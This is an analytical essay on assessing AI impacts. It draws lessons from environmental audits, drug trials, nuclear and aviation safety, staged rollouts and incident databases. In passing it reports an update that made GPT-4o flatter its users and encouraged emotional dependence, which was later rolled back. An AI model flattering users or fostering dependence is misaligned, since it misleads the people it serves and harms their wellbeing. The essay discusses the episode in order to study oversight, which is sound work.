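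All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate people better. But imitating a person's survey answers is much easier than imitating how that person would change over months of use. Researchers could test whether models can imitate such changes by simulating a past release, such as the GPT-4o update, with a model whose training data ended before it. They could then compare the agents' behaviour with that of ChatGPT's users.

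## How well impact assessment worked for earlier technologies

Nobody seems to have compared a large set of AI impact assessments with what happened afterwards, but other fields have had time to make this comparison with their own assessments. US agencies have written environmental impact statements since 1970, and regulators have assessed medicines, nuclear reactors and airliners for decades.

### Environmental impact statements

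The US National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to publish an impact statement before it takes a major action that could significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. The agency must consider alternatives, including doing nothing, and let the public comment on a draft.

Paul Culhane's team audited 29 of these statements and found 1,105 forecasts, on subjects from soil erosion to school places (*Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management*, conference papers, Environment Canada, 1987). Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained a number, and only one gave a numerical probability for an impact.

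The team then looked for evidence on 239 impacts in official records and in 120 interviews with people who knew the projects:

| What happened | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast | 65 | 27% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| Clearly larger or smaller than forecast | 35 | 15% |
| No clear impact, though the statement forecast one | 18 | 8% |
| Inconsistent with the forecast, usually in the wrong direction | 15 | 6% |
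| Other, such as disputed or not yet due | 42 | 18% |

A strict auditor would accept only the 27% of forecasts that were close. Accepting the vague ones too would double that to 54%. One statement forecast that schools in St Paul, Minnesota, had enough capacity for children from a new housing development. Culhane reckoned that anything from a fall in pupil numbers to a doubling would have fitted this forecast. He still thinks it was sensible, because the law was meant to make agencies consider consequences and open their plans to scrutiny, not to produce data for auditors.

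Some of the clearest errors were about what other people would do. A statement for a housing estate in Virginia said there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot" a nearby firing range, but in April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens there. In Massachusetts, engineers deepened a shipping channel for larger tankers, but the power station that was their main customer closed at about the same time, and the number of deep-draught ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25.

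Culhane's team found only three impacts that the statements had not anticipated, and only one of them was harmful. This is encouraging, but the interviews were better suited to finding local effects than distant ones. In the same collection, Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel review the US government's surveys of 1853–55 for a transcontinental railway. The survey reports never mentioned the threat to the bison, whose near-extinction Thompson and Wetzel consider one of the railway's worst effects. Much of that harm came from the hunting and trade that the railway made possible, not from the track.

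#### British and Australian audits

A British team, Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson, listed 791 predictions of the impacts of two oil terminals, a steelworks and a reservoir, but could judge the accuracy of only 77. Of these, 44 were accurate, and the inaccurate ones tended to be of impacts that never happened.

At the Flotta oil terminal, 395 of the 459 predictions depended on conditions that had not occurred, such as an oil spill in a particular wind. This is acceptable in a forecast meant for emergencies. The Redcar steelworks assessment had a more serious problem, because the designers later changed the plans and made 160 of the 220 predictions irrelevant. Nearby monitors also measured air pollution from all sources together, so the auditors couldn't isolate the steelworks' share.

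A later British audit had better results. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could check 488 of these and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of the predictions they could check and 44% of the total.

The first national audit of impact forecasts covered Australia and was published in 1991. It included only important forecasts that were numerical and testable. Their accuracy, measured by how close each forecast came to the outcome, averaged 44%. Forecasts were less accurate where the impact turned out worse than expected (33%) than where it was as expected or milder (53%). Part of that gap arises because the second group includes every exact forecast. Even so, the underestimates were large, and underestimating an impact leaves people unprepared for it.

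General knowledge about a type of project can also be a better guide than the project's own impact statement. In *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, Maest, Kuipers and colleagues compared predicted and actual water quality at 24 US mines. Problems during operation affected nearly all the mines that were close to water and had a moderate or high potential for acid drainage or leaching. An assessor could have identified both conditions before mining began. Earthworks, which campaigns against mining pollution, funded the research (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2008, *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*).

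### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give early indications of the likely good and bad effects of new technologies, including social and political ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress withdrew its funding in 1995.

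Reviewers since then have mostly judged whether the Office of Technology Assessment was useful, not whether its forecasts were right. Many people found its reports balanced and authoritative. Its work also helped to shape laws on energy, health care and the environment, and the office's own *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* lists this influence as part of its legacy. Critics found the reports slow, expensive and sometimes biased. They also thought the office was inconsistent in identifying the ethical and social implications of new technology, which is a serious criticism because it was created partly to find unintended effects.

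Nobody seems to have audited the OTA's forecasts the way Culhane audited impact statements. An audit would be difficult, because a warning that led Congress to prevent the harm would look like a false alarm. The OTA's record is therefore good evidence that legislators can use technology assessments, but very weak evidence of their accuracy.

### Medicines

Drug regulators have a stronger method, because they require companies to try a medicine on people in stages. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the stages:

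| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Collect more safety data and plan the larger trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Test the benefit and look for rarer or slower side effects | About 25–30% |
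| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Continue to monitor safety | |

Multiplying these rates suggests that only 6–7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Some fail because they don't work and others because they are unsafe. Either way, a bad result usually stops the product, which is not true of an environmental impact statement or of most AI impact assessments.

Drug trials still miss rare effects. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to chatbot replies. At that rate, about 1,000 in a million patients would have the reaction.

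A control group, whose members don't receive the new drug, helps researchers detect when a drug causes extra cases of an already common illness. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient has one while taking a new painkiller has little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it than among those who took a placebo.

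#### Safety problems after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to their abstract, 71 of them (32%) later had a safety event, meaning a safety withdrawal, a new "boxed" warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or a public safety communication. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

Only three of the 222 medicines left the market for safety reasons. Regulators seldom judged a drug too dangerous to sell after it had passed its trials, but the trials often missed something that doctors needed to know. *How safe are new drugs?* reports a similar record in Canada, where 22 of the 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons.

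Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, possibly because of time pressure. But a quick review isn't necessarily careless, since some drugs are probably easier to judge. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had safety events at less than half the rate of others.

A more recent study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), covered 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on indirect signs of benefit. Of these, 36 (69%) had later safety actions, typically after 2.2 years. Most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the 69% is not directly comparable with their figure. In the categories that both studies used, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a later event,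 though over a shorter period.

The number of problems found also depends on how hard regulators look. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found that 53 of 185 new medicines had a safety communication or withdrawal in at least one of four countries. Of the same 185 medicines, the French regulator had issued a communication for 50 and the Spanish regulator for 21. The 32% in the United States likewise includes only problems that regulators found and acted on, so the true share may be higher.

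### Nuclear power

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to measure in a trial, so engineers calculate their probability. The best-known early attempt is the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government. His team used event trees and fault trees to examine two American reactors and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the calculated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts over that time is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is about 22%. The partial melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 therefore doesn't prove the calculation wrong.

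The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, major accidents have melted five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If melts were independent, the chance of five or more at the predicted rate would be about 0.4%. If Fukushima is counted as one melt, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%.

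This comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen's team, since they never examined Chernobyl's Soviet design. Fukushima is more instructive because one tsunami disabled most of the plant's backup generators, so reactors whose failures should have been independent failed together. The calculated rate may have been a few times too low, but assuming that reactors fail independently would have been a much larger error.

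The study was more useful for identifying what needed fixing than for estimating how often reactors would fail. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and they could not tell whether those estimates were too high or too low. But it had also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

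### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators use an even smaller number. Any single failure that would probably destroy a large airliner must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. They derived the limit from experience:

1. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one in 10 million hours.
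3. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, which leaves one in a billion hours for each.

No manufacturer can directly test for a failure rate measured over a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to fly that many. Engineers instead combine measured failure rates for individual parts, which requires knowing how the parts can fail and whether they can fail together.

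Flying has become much safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better training, air traffic control and accident investigation all contributed, so the improvement doesn't show that the system's calculated rates are right.

#### A change after the assessment

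The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed two different kinds of reading to activate, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time.

During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and needed only one kind of reading to activate. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that key certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not known about the revision, so they had assessed a much weaker system than the one that went into service.

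Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not regain control.

Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS misfire and respond within seconds, so it rated a misfire in normal flight as "major", a category that allows about one in 100,000 flight hours. Its estimate of how often MCAS would misfire may have been acceptable, because MCAS is known to have misfired on three flights in roughly a million hours, which is within that limit. If Boeing had rated a misfire as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and a design that relied on one sensor could not have met it.

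After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA did not let it carry passengers again for 20 months.

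### How AI compares

AI is harder to assess than these technologies in some ways and easier in others:

| | Dam or factory | Medicine | Airliner | AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Site or purpose** | One site | Approved uses, though doctors may prescribe it for others | Carrying people and goods | Almost any request |
| **Change after assessment** | Mostly before construction | Almost none | Occasional, and subject to approval | Every few weeks or months |
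| **Copies** | One | The same drug in many different bodies | Hundreds or thousands | One model with up to hundreds of millions of users |
| **Assessor** | The agency behind the project, with outside review | The company runs trials and a regulator decides | The manufacturer, under a regulator | Mostly the developer |
| **Outcome to measure** | Pollution, wildlife, jobs | Illness and death, against a control group | Accidents | Faulty replies, but seldom their effect on people |
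| **Recall** | Nearly impossible | Weeks or months | Days to ground the fleet | Hours or days, unless others hold copies |

The speed of change matters most, because it limits how long evidence stays useful. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so a ten-year-old trial still applies to the pills sold today. A drug's harms typically take 4.2 years to come to light. If a chatbot's harm took as long to emerge and the developer replaced the model every six months, the model would have been replaced eight times by then, and researchers would struggle to tell which version was responsible.

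#### Cheap tests and complete logs

AI systems are easier to test at scale than drugs. A phase 3 trial can take four years to observe 3,000 people, while Williams and colleagues replayed about 1.3 million conversations. The larger sample makes the replay's results more precise, but a replay counts only faulty replies, which matter less than the illness and death that a drug trial measures directly.

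Developers could combine the two approaches by using a control group, as drug trials do. Suppose a form of emotional dependence affects one user in 200 with the current model and one in 100 with its replacement. Randomly assigning about 4,700 people to each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large chatbot company could recruit that many volunteers quickly. The trial would still have to last long enough for dependence to develop, and the developer would have to measure dependence itself. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update compared the right groups but measured how much people liked the answers instead.

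AI services can also keep unusually good records. Culhane's team found adequate numerical data for only 53% of the impacts it examined, whereas an AI company can store every request and reply, subject to privacy rules. OpenAI's logs let it check its forecasts for 20 kinds of fault soon after release. Such logs don't record what users did after closing the app, and outsiders usually can't see them. An air accident investigator can examine the wreckage as well as the flight recorder, but someone investigating a chatbot may have only the conversation.

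#### Rapid recall and rapid spread

OpenAI removed the update that made its model flatter users within about five days of starting its release, while the FAA took 20 months to return the 737 MAX to passenger service.

Much of that advantage disappears when we account for exposure. If the number of people taking a new daily pill rose steadily from zero to a million over 4.2 years, they would take about 770 million pills. In mid-2025, ChatGPT handled that many messages in a little over seven hours. A message is usually much less dangerous than a pill, but exposure this fast makes the ability to roll back a model a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Restoring the old model also doesn't reverse a benefit refusal or a bad medical decision that someone has already acted on.

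### Which lessons carry over

The audits of environmental statements offer the most direct lesson, which is to write forecasts that someone can check. The housing agency in the earlier example could replace "some tenants may fall behind on rent" with "between 200 and 400 of the 6,000 honest households will fall into arrears during the first year, according to their landlords' records". The second forecast can be checked because it includes a number, a group, a period and a source of data. The agency would have to arrange access to the records before launch, or it could have the same problem as the auditors at Redcar, who had plenty of measurements but couldn't use them to answer their question.

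An assessment should also state the limits of the design it covers. For MCAS, these would have included 0.6 degrees of movement and the use of two kinds of reading, and a change to either would have required a new assessment. For the online shop's refund agent, the assessment might cover refunds of up to €50, one named model and one payment system. Raising the refund limit to €500 is a tiny change to the software, but the largest mistaken refund the agent could issue without approval would then cost ten times as much. Developers change AI systems too often to repeat the whole assessment each time, so they need to decide in advance which changes require a new one.

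Independent assessors are worth having, but independence alone did not ensure an adequate review of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing, yet it approved a system that some FAA engineers did not fully know about. An outside assessor of an AI system needs to be told about every important change and have the power to delay the release. Most AI assessment laws in force or planned do not provide for both.

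The numerical methods used in nuclear power and aviation carry over less well to AI. They depend on parts with stable failure rates and on a reasonably complete list of ways to fail. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from the records of thousands of similar pumps, but a new AI model's failure rate can change with the wording of a request. Regulators could assume that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, but nobody has a comparable number for a general-purpose chatbot. The methods fit better when an AI system does one narrow job and is constrained by ordinary safeguards, such as a spending limit, because engineers can measure how often those safeguards fail.

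These success rates do not transfer to AI. The fact that a third of medicines needed new warnings does not mean that a third of AI models will, and Culhane's finding of only three unanticipated harms does not mean that such harms will be rare with AI. The projects he studied mostly affected people who lived nearby and could see the dam or the road, but when a change to a search algorithm reduces a newspaper's income in another country, the people affected may not know that anything has changed.

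AI developers could benefit from learning from accidents as aviation does, but the method would need some adaptation. Airliners of the same type stay in service for decades, so investigators who find a faulty part can prevent the same accident in aircraft that are already flying. A finding about one AI model may be out of date by the time investigators publish it. Findings about permissions, missing fallbacks or misleading measures of success should stay useful longer, because developers often leave these unchanged when they replace the model.

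## Effects that appear only after release: staged rollout, monitoring and reversal

Some effects come from how people adapt to a system, so nobody can observe them until people use it. David Collingridge described the resulting problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

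*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not foresee the air pollution. The pollution is now easy to measure, but change is difficult because so much else depends on cars.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and undone at little expense. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists his related advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preventing any one from becoming too entrenched. He also thought a system of many small units is more flexible than one with a few very large units.

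Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that developers can't decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes ahead. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He concludes that some forecasting is necessary, and that developers should pursue some correctable options without requiring every option to be correctable. The objection is sound, but it matters less for AI services that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can estimate the cost of keeping the previous version ready. The cost of monitoring for harms that nobody has thought of is much harder to estimate, though.

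### Properties of a system and outcomes of its use

Paz (2025) argues in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act and other leading frameworks "conflate ex ante assessment with ex post outcomes". These frameworks classify a system by features known before release, such as its intended use, as if these determined the harm it will do. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) similarly points out that tests of a model's capabilities largely do not measure how people adapt to it, misuse it or rely on it too much.

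Suppose a model finds 90% of tumours in a test, and so do doctors working alone. An assessor who assumes that their misses are independent might expect the two together to find 99%. But if doctors who have the model look less carefully and find only half of the tumours it misses, the total is 95%. The model performs as it did in the test, but five times as many tumours are missed as the assessor expected.

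Paz draws on his research into why students drop out of university. His early models were accurate partly because their "predictions" at entry used information about students' later progress. Without that information, the models were less accurate but more useful, because they relied only on what staff knew at the time. He recommends that AI assessors likewise separate what they can know at the design stage, at release and during use. His criticism is slightly unfair to the AI Act, which also requires reports of serious incidents after release, but it does apply to the decision to release.

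### Staged rollout as an experiment

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and then increases the share step by step. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) describes this practice as nearly universal on large online platforms, which use it mainly to catch software bugs and bad reactions early. LinkedIn, for instance, uses it for all of its more than 5,000 experiments a year.

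Consider again the assistant that people use 100 million times a day. The old version causes harm once in 200,000 uses and the new one, unknown to the developer, once in 100,000. A rollout that works as an experiment has four parts:

- **Stages:** the new version goes to 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and 100%, with at least a week at each stage.
- **Comparison group:** another 1%, chosen at random, keeps the old version, so a busy week affects both groups alike.
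- **Stopping rule:** the developer decides in advance what difference, on which measure and after how long, will halt the rollout.
- **Rollback:** the old version is ready to run, and a named person can order its return.

In the first week, the developer should expect about 70 harmful events in the new group and 35 in the comparison group, a gap too large to attribute to chance. A full release would have caused 7,000 in the same week. However, if the developer detects only one harmful event in ten, it would need about ten weeks to collect the same evidence.

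The stopping rule must also account for repeated checks. If the developer halts the rollout whenever a comparison passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and checks ten times at even intervals, it will stop a harmless version about 19% of the time. After a few false alarms, staff may start ignoring real ones.

#### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three changes made its coding agent worse in the spring of 2026:

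| Change | In effect | Why checks missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed only slightly lower intelligence, but users disliked the trade |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
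| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | The original tests showed no loss; a broader set later found a 3% drop on one test |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. *A postmortem of three recent issues* had described the same difficulty with three earlier bugs. Keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version would have shown what normal variation looked like. Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the faults, and has promised broader tests, waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less intelligent.

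### What a test on 1% of users cannot show

An A/B test assumes that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*. Suppose a search engine adds AI summaries of the news. Users who get them rate the service 72 out of 100 instead of 70, and visit news sites 60% less often. Suppose also that many local news sites close once they lose a quarter of their visits, and that everyone's rating then drops by 10 points because there is less news to find or summarise.

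| Users with summaries | Visits that news sites lose | Rating with summaries | Rating without | Difference in the A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| 20% | 12% | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| 50% | 30% | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 100% | 60% | 62 | – | – |

The test shows a gain of 2 points at every stage, but full release lowers the rating by 8 points, from 70 to 62. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) calls the effect of full release the *total treatment effect*, the difference between everyone having the new version and nobody having it. Adding more users to the test would not correct its result, because both groups lose the same newspapers.

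Boyarsky and colleagues propose comparing the stages of a rollout by fitting several models of how users affect each other and keeping the one that best predicts a stage left out of the fitting. This can work if the effect grows steadily, but in the example no effect has appeared by the 20% stage. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) reports that one such method becomes far too imprecise when the effect follows a curve, especially if few people have the new version.

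A developer could instead release the summaries to everyone in one region and nobody in another, but the comparison would show the effect of the closures only after they had happened. Measuring visits to news sites during the 1% test would be better. It would already show the 60% drop among users with summaries, which should prompt the developer to ask how publishers would cope if everyone had the summaries.

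#### Effects that take months

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Experiments typically last from three days to three months. On social media, a change to content ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test shows about 28% of it.

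Effects can also change direction over time. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have favoured removing the controls.

Most participants thought such reversals were rare. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies run few long experiments and stop obviously bad ones early. The results also mostly concern activity and revenue. If a chatbot makes people dependent on it, their activity goes up and stays up, so these measures would not reveal the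 harm.

### What monitoring must record

To check a forecast, a developer or deployer needs to record:

- the forecast itself, its date and the version of the system it covers;
- which version each person had, and when;
- the number of uses as well as the number of failures;
- what happened to people afterwards, including people who never used the system;
- how often the same outcome occurs without the system.

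The last item is easy to forget. The housing agency in the earlier example forecast that about 300 of 6,000 honest households would fall behind on rent while it investigated them. Suppose it later counts 300. If 2% of similar households fall behind in any six weeks, 120 of those 300 would have done so without the tool, so the tool caused 180. The forecast matches the count but overstates the tool's effect by two-thirds.

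Data on outcomes are hardest to collect for people who don't use the service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests combining field tests with usage data to study effects on users, such as changes in their mental health. It also estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. A company's logs contain nothing about these people, although they may read or apply for things the systems produce, or live with the results.

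Someone must also have the power to act on the record. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that an institution can correct itself only if evidence reaches a person who has authority over the contract or the deployment and who must give reasons for their response. An advisory panel whose findings never reach that person informs the institution without making it better able to correct itself.

### What incident data show

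Outsiders rarely see company logs, so they depend largely on public databases of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues applied the following rules when they compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings in November 2026:

- A harmful event or continuing episode counts once, together with any later lawsuits.
- A language model labels each incident with one of 24 risk types and records who suffered and which companies provided or deployed the system. On 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with those of a human coder.
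- The same model labels passages about AI in the risk sections of filings.
- A company has disclosed a risk if its filing covers the same risk type, even in general terms. Reporting the incident itself also counts as disclosure afterwards.

| | Disclosed beforehand | Not disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 | 99 |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 | 950 |

Companies seldom added a risk to their filings after an incident. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type they had not already disclosed, only 99 (9%) led to a disclosure in the next filing or a report of the event. Companies reported just 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The overall share of incidents never covered by disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms, such as the Turkish news outlets' loss of traffic, the share was still 96% from 2024 onwards.

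The databases rely on press coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. The comparison also leaves out companies that did not file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Matching by risk type is lenient, so the true rate of disclosure is probably lower. The databases also do not count uses, so they would show incidents doubling even if use had tripled and the incident rate had fallen by a third.

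### What makes reversal hard

A developer that can restore an old version may still have little reason to do so. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, after a court approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy case earlier that year. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' disclosures.

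Once a developer shares a model's weights, even with a limited group, recipients can spread them without the developer's consent, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it had no way to delete those already on people's computers.

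Users can become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In April, it had rolled back an update that had made the same model more flattering. If a model's manner encourages attachment, the users it affects most may be the ones who most oppose its removal.

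People may also lose the skills they need to work without the system. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, switching the AI off would leave patients worse off than before the hospital introduced it, at least until the doctors regained their skill.

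Other products may also depend on the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of its Codex programming model about three days' notice that it would close access. Researchers objected because about a hundred academic papers had relied on Codex, and nobody could repeat those experiments without it. OpenAI then agreed to keep it available to researchers. A business that had built a product on Codex would have had about three days to rewrite and retest that product. Such dependence is the entrenchment Collingridge described, and it can develop within months when thousands of companies build on one service.

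### Withholding release or learning from a limited one

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which resembles the Collingridge dilemma. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Developers have a similar choice between withholding a system until they have finished assessing it and releasing it to a few people to learn more.

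Suppose that, compared with the current version, a new medical assistant at full use has a 90% chance of preventing 100 harmful errors a day and a 10% chance of causing 2,000 more a day. A ten-day trial on 1% of users would cause 200 extra errors if the new version is worse, which is an expected 20 errors given the 10% chance. A six-month delay would allow 18,000 avoidable errors if the new version is better, which is an expected 16,200 given the 90% chance.

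The trial and the delay harm different people. Errors in the trial harm early users and those around them. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to the risk and have doctors watching them, whereas chatbot users often don't know they are in a test. The delay harms people who would have received better advice, and they will probably never find out. The developer earns money from an early release and bears little of the harm to outsiders, so it has a reason to prefer the trial even when the numbers are less favourable. An independent body could decide in advance when the trial must stop, and the developer could recruit volunteers and agree beforehand to compensate anyone the trial harms.

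Withholding a system is better when a trial can't limit the damage. If one failure could black out a region's power grid, giving the system to only one operator is little protection. A trial is also misleading if the harm appears only at full adoption, as with the news summaries, because a good result encourages the developer to go ahead. But a longer assessment before release may not reveal that harm either, because the harm depends on what publishers and readers do. The developer would have to study the mechanism separately, for example by asking publishers what loss of visits they could survive.

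The form of release matters as much as its size. A developer that is unsure about a model can first offer it only on its own servers, because it can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public.
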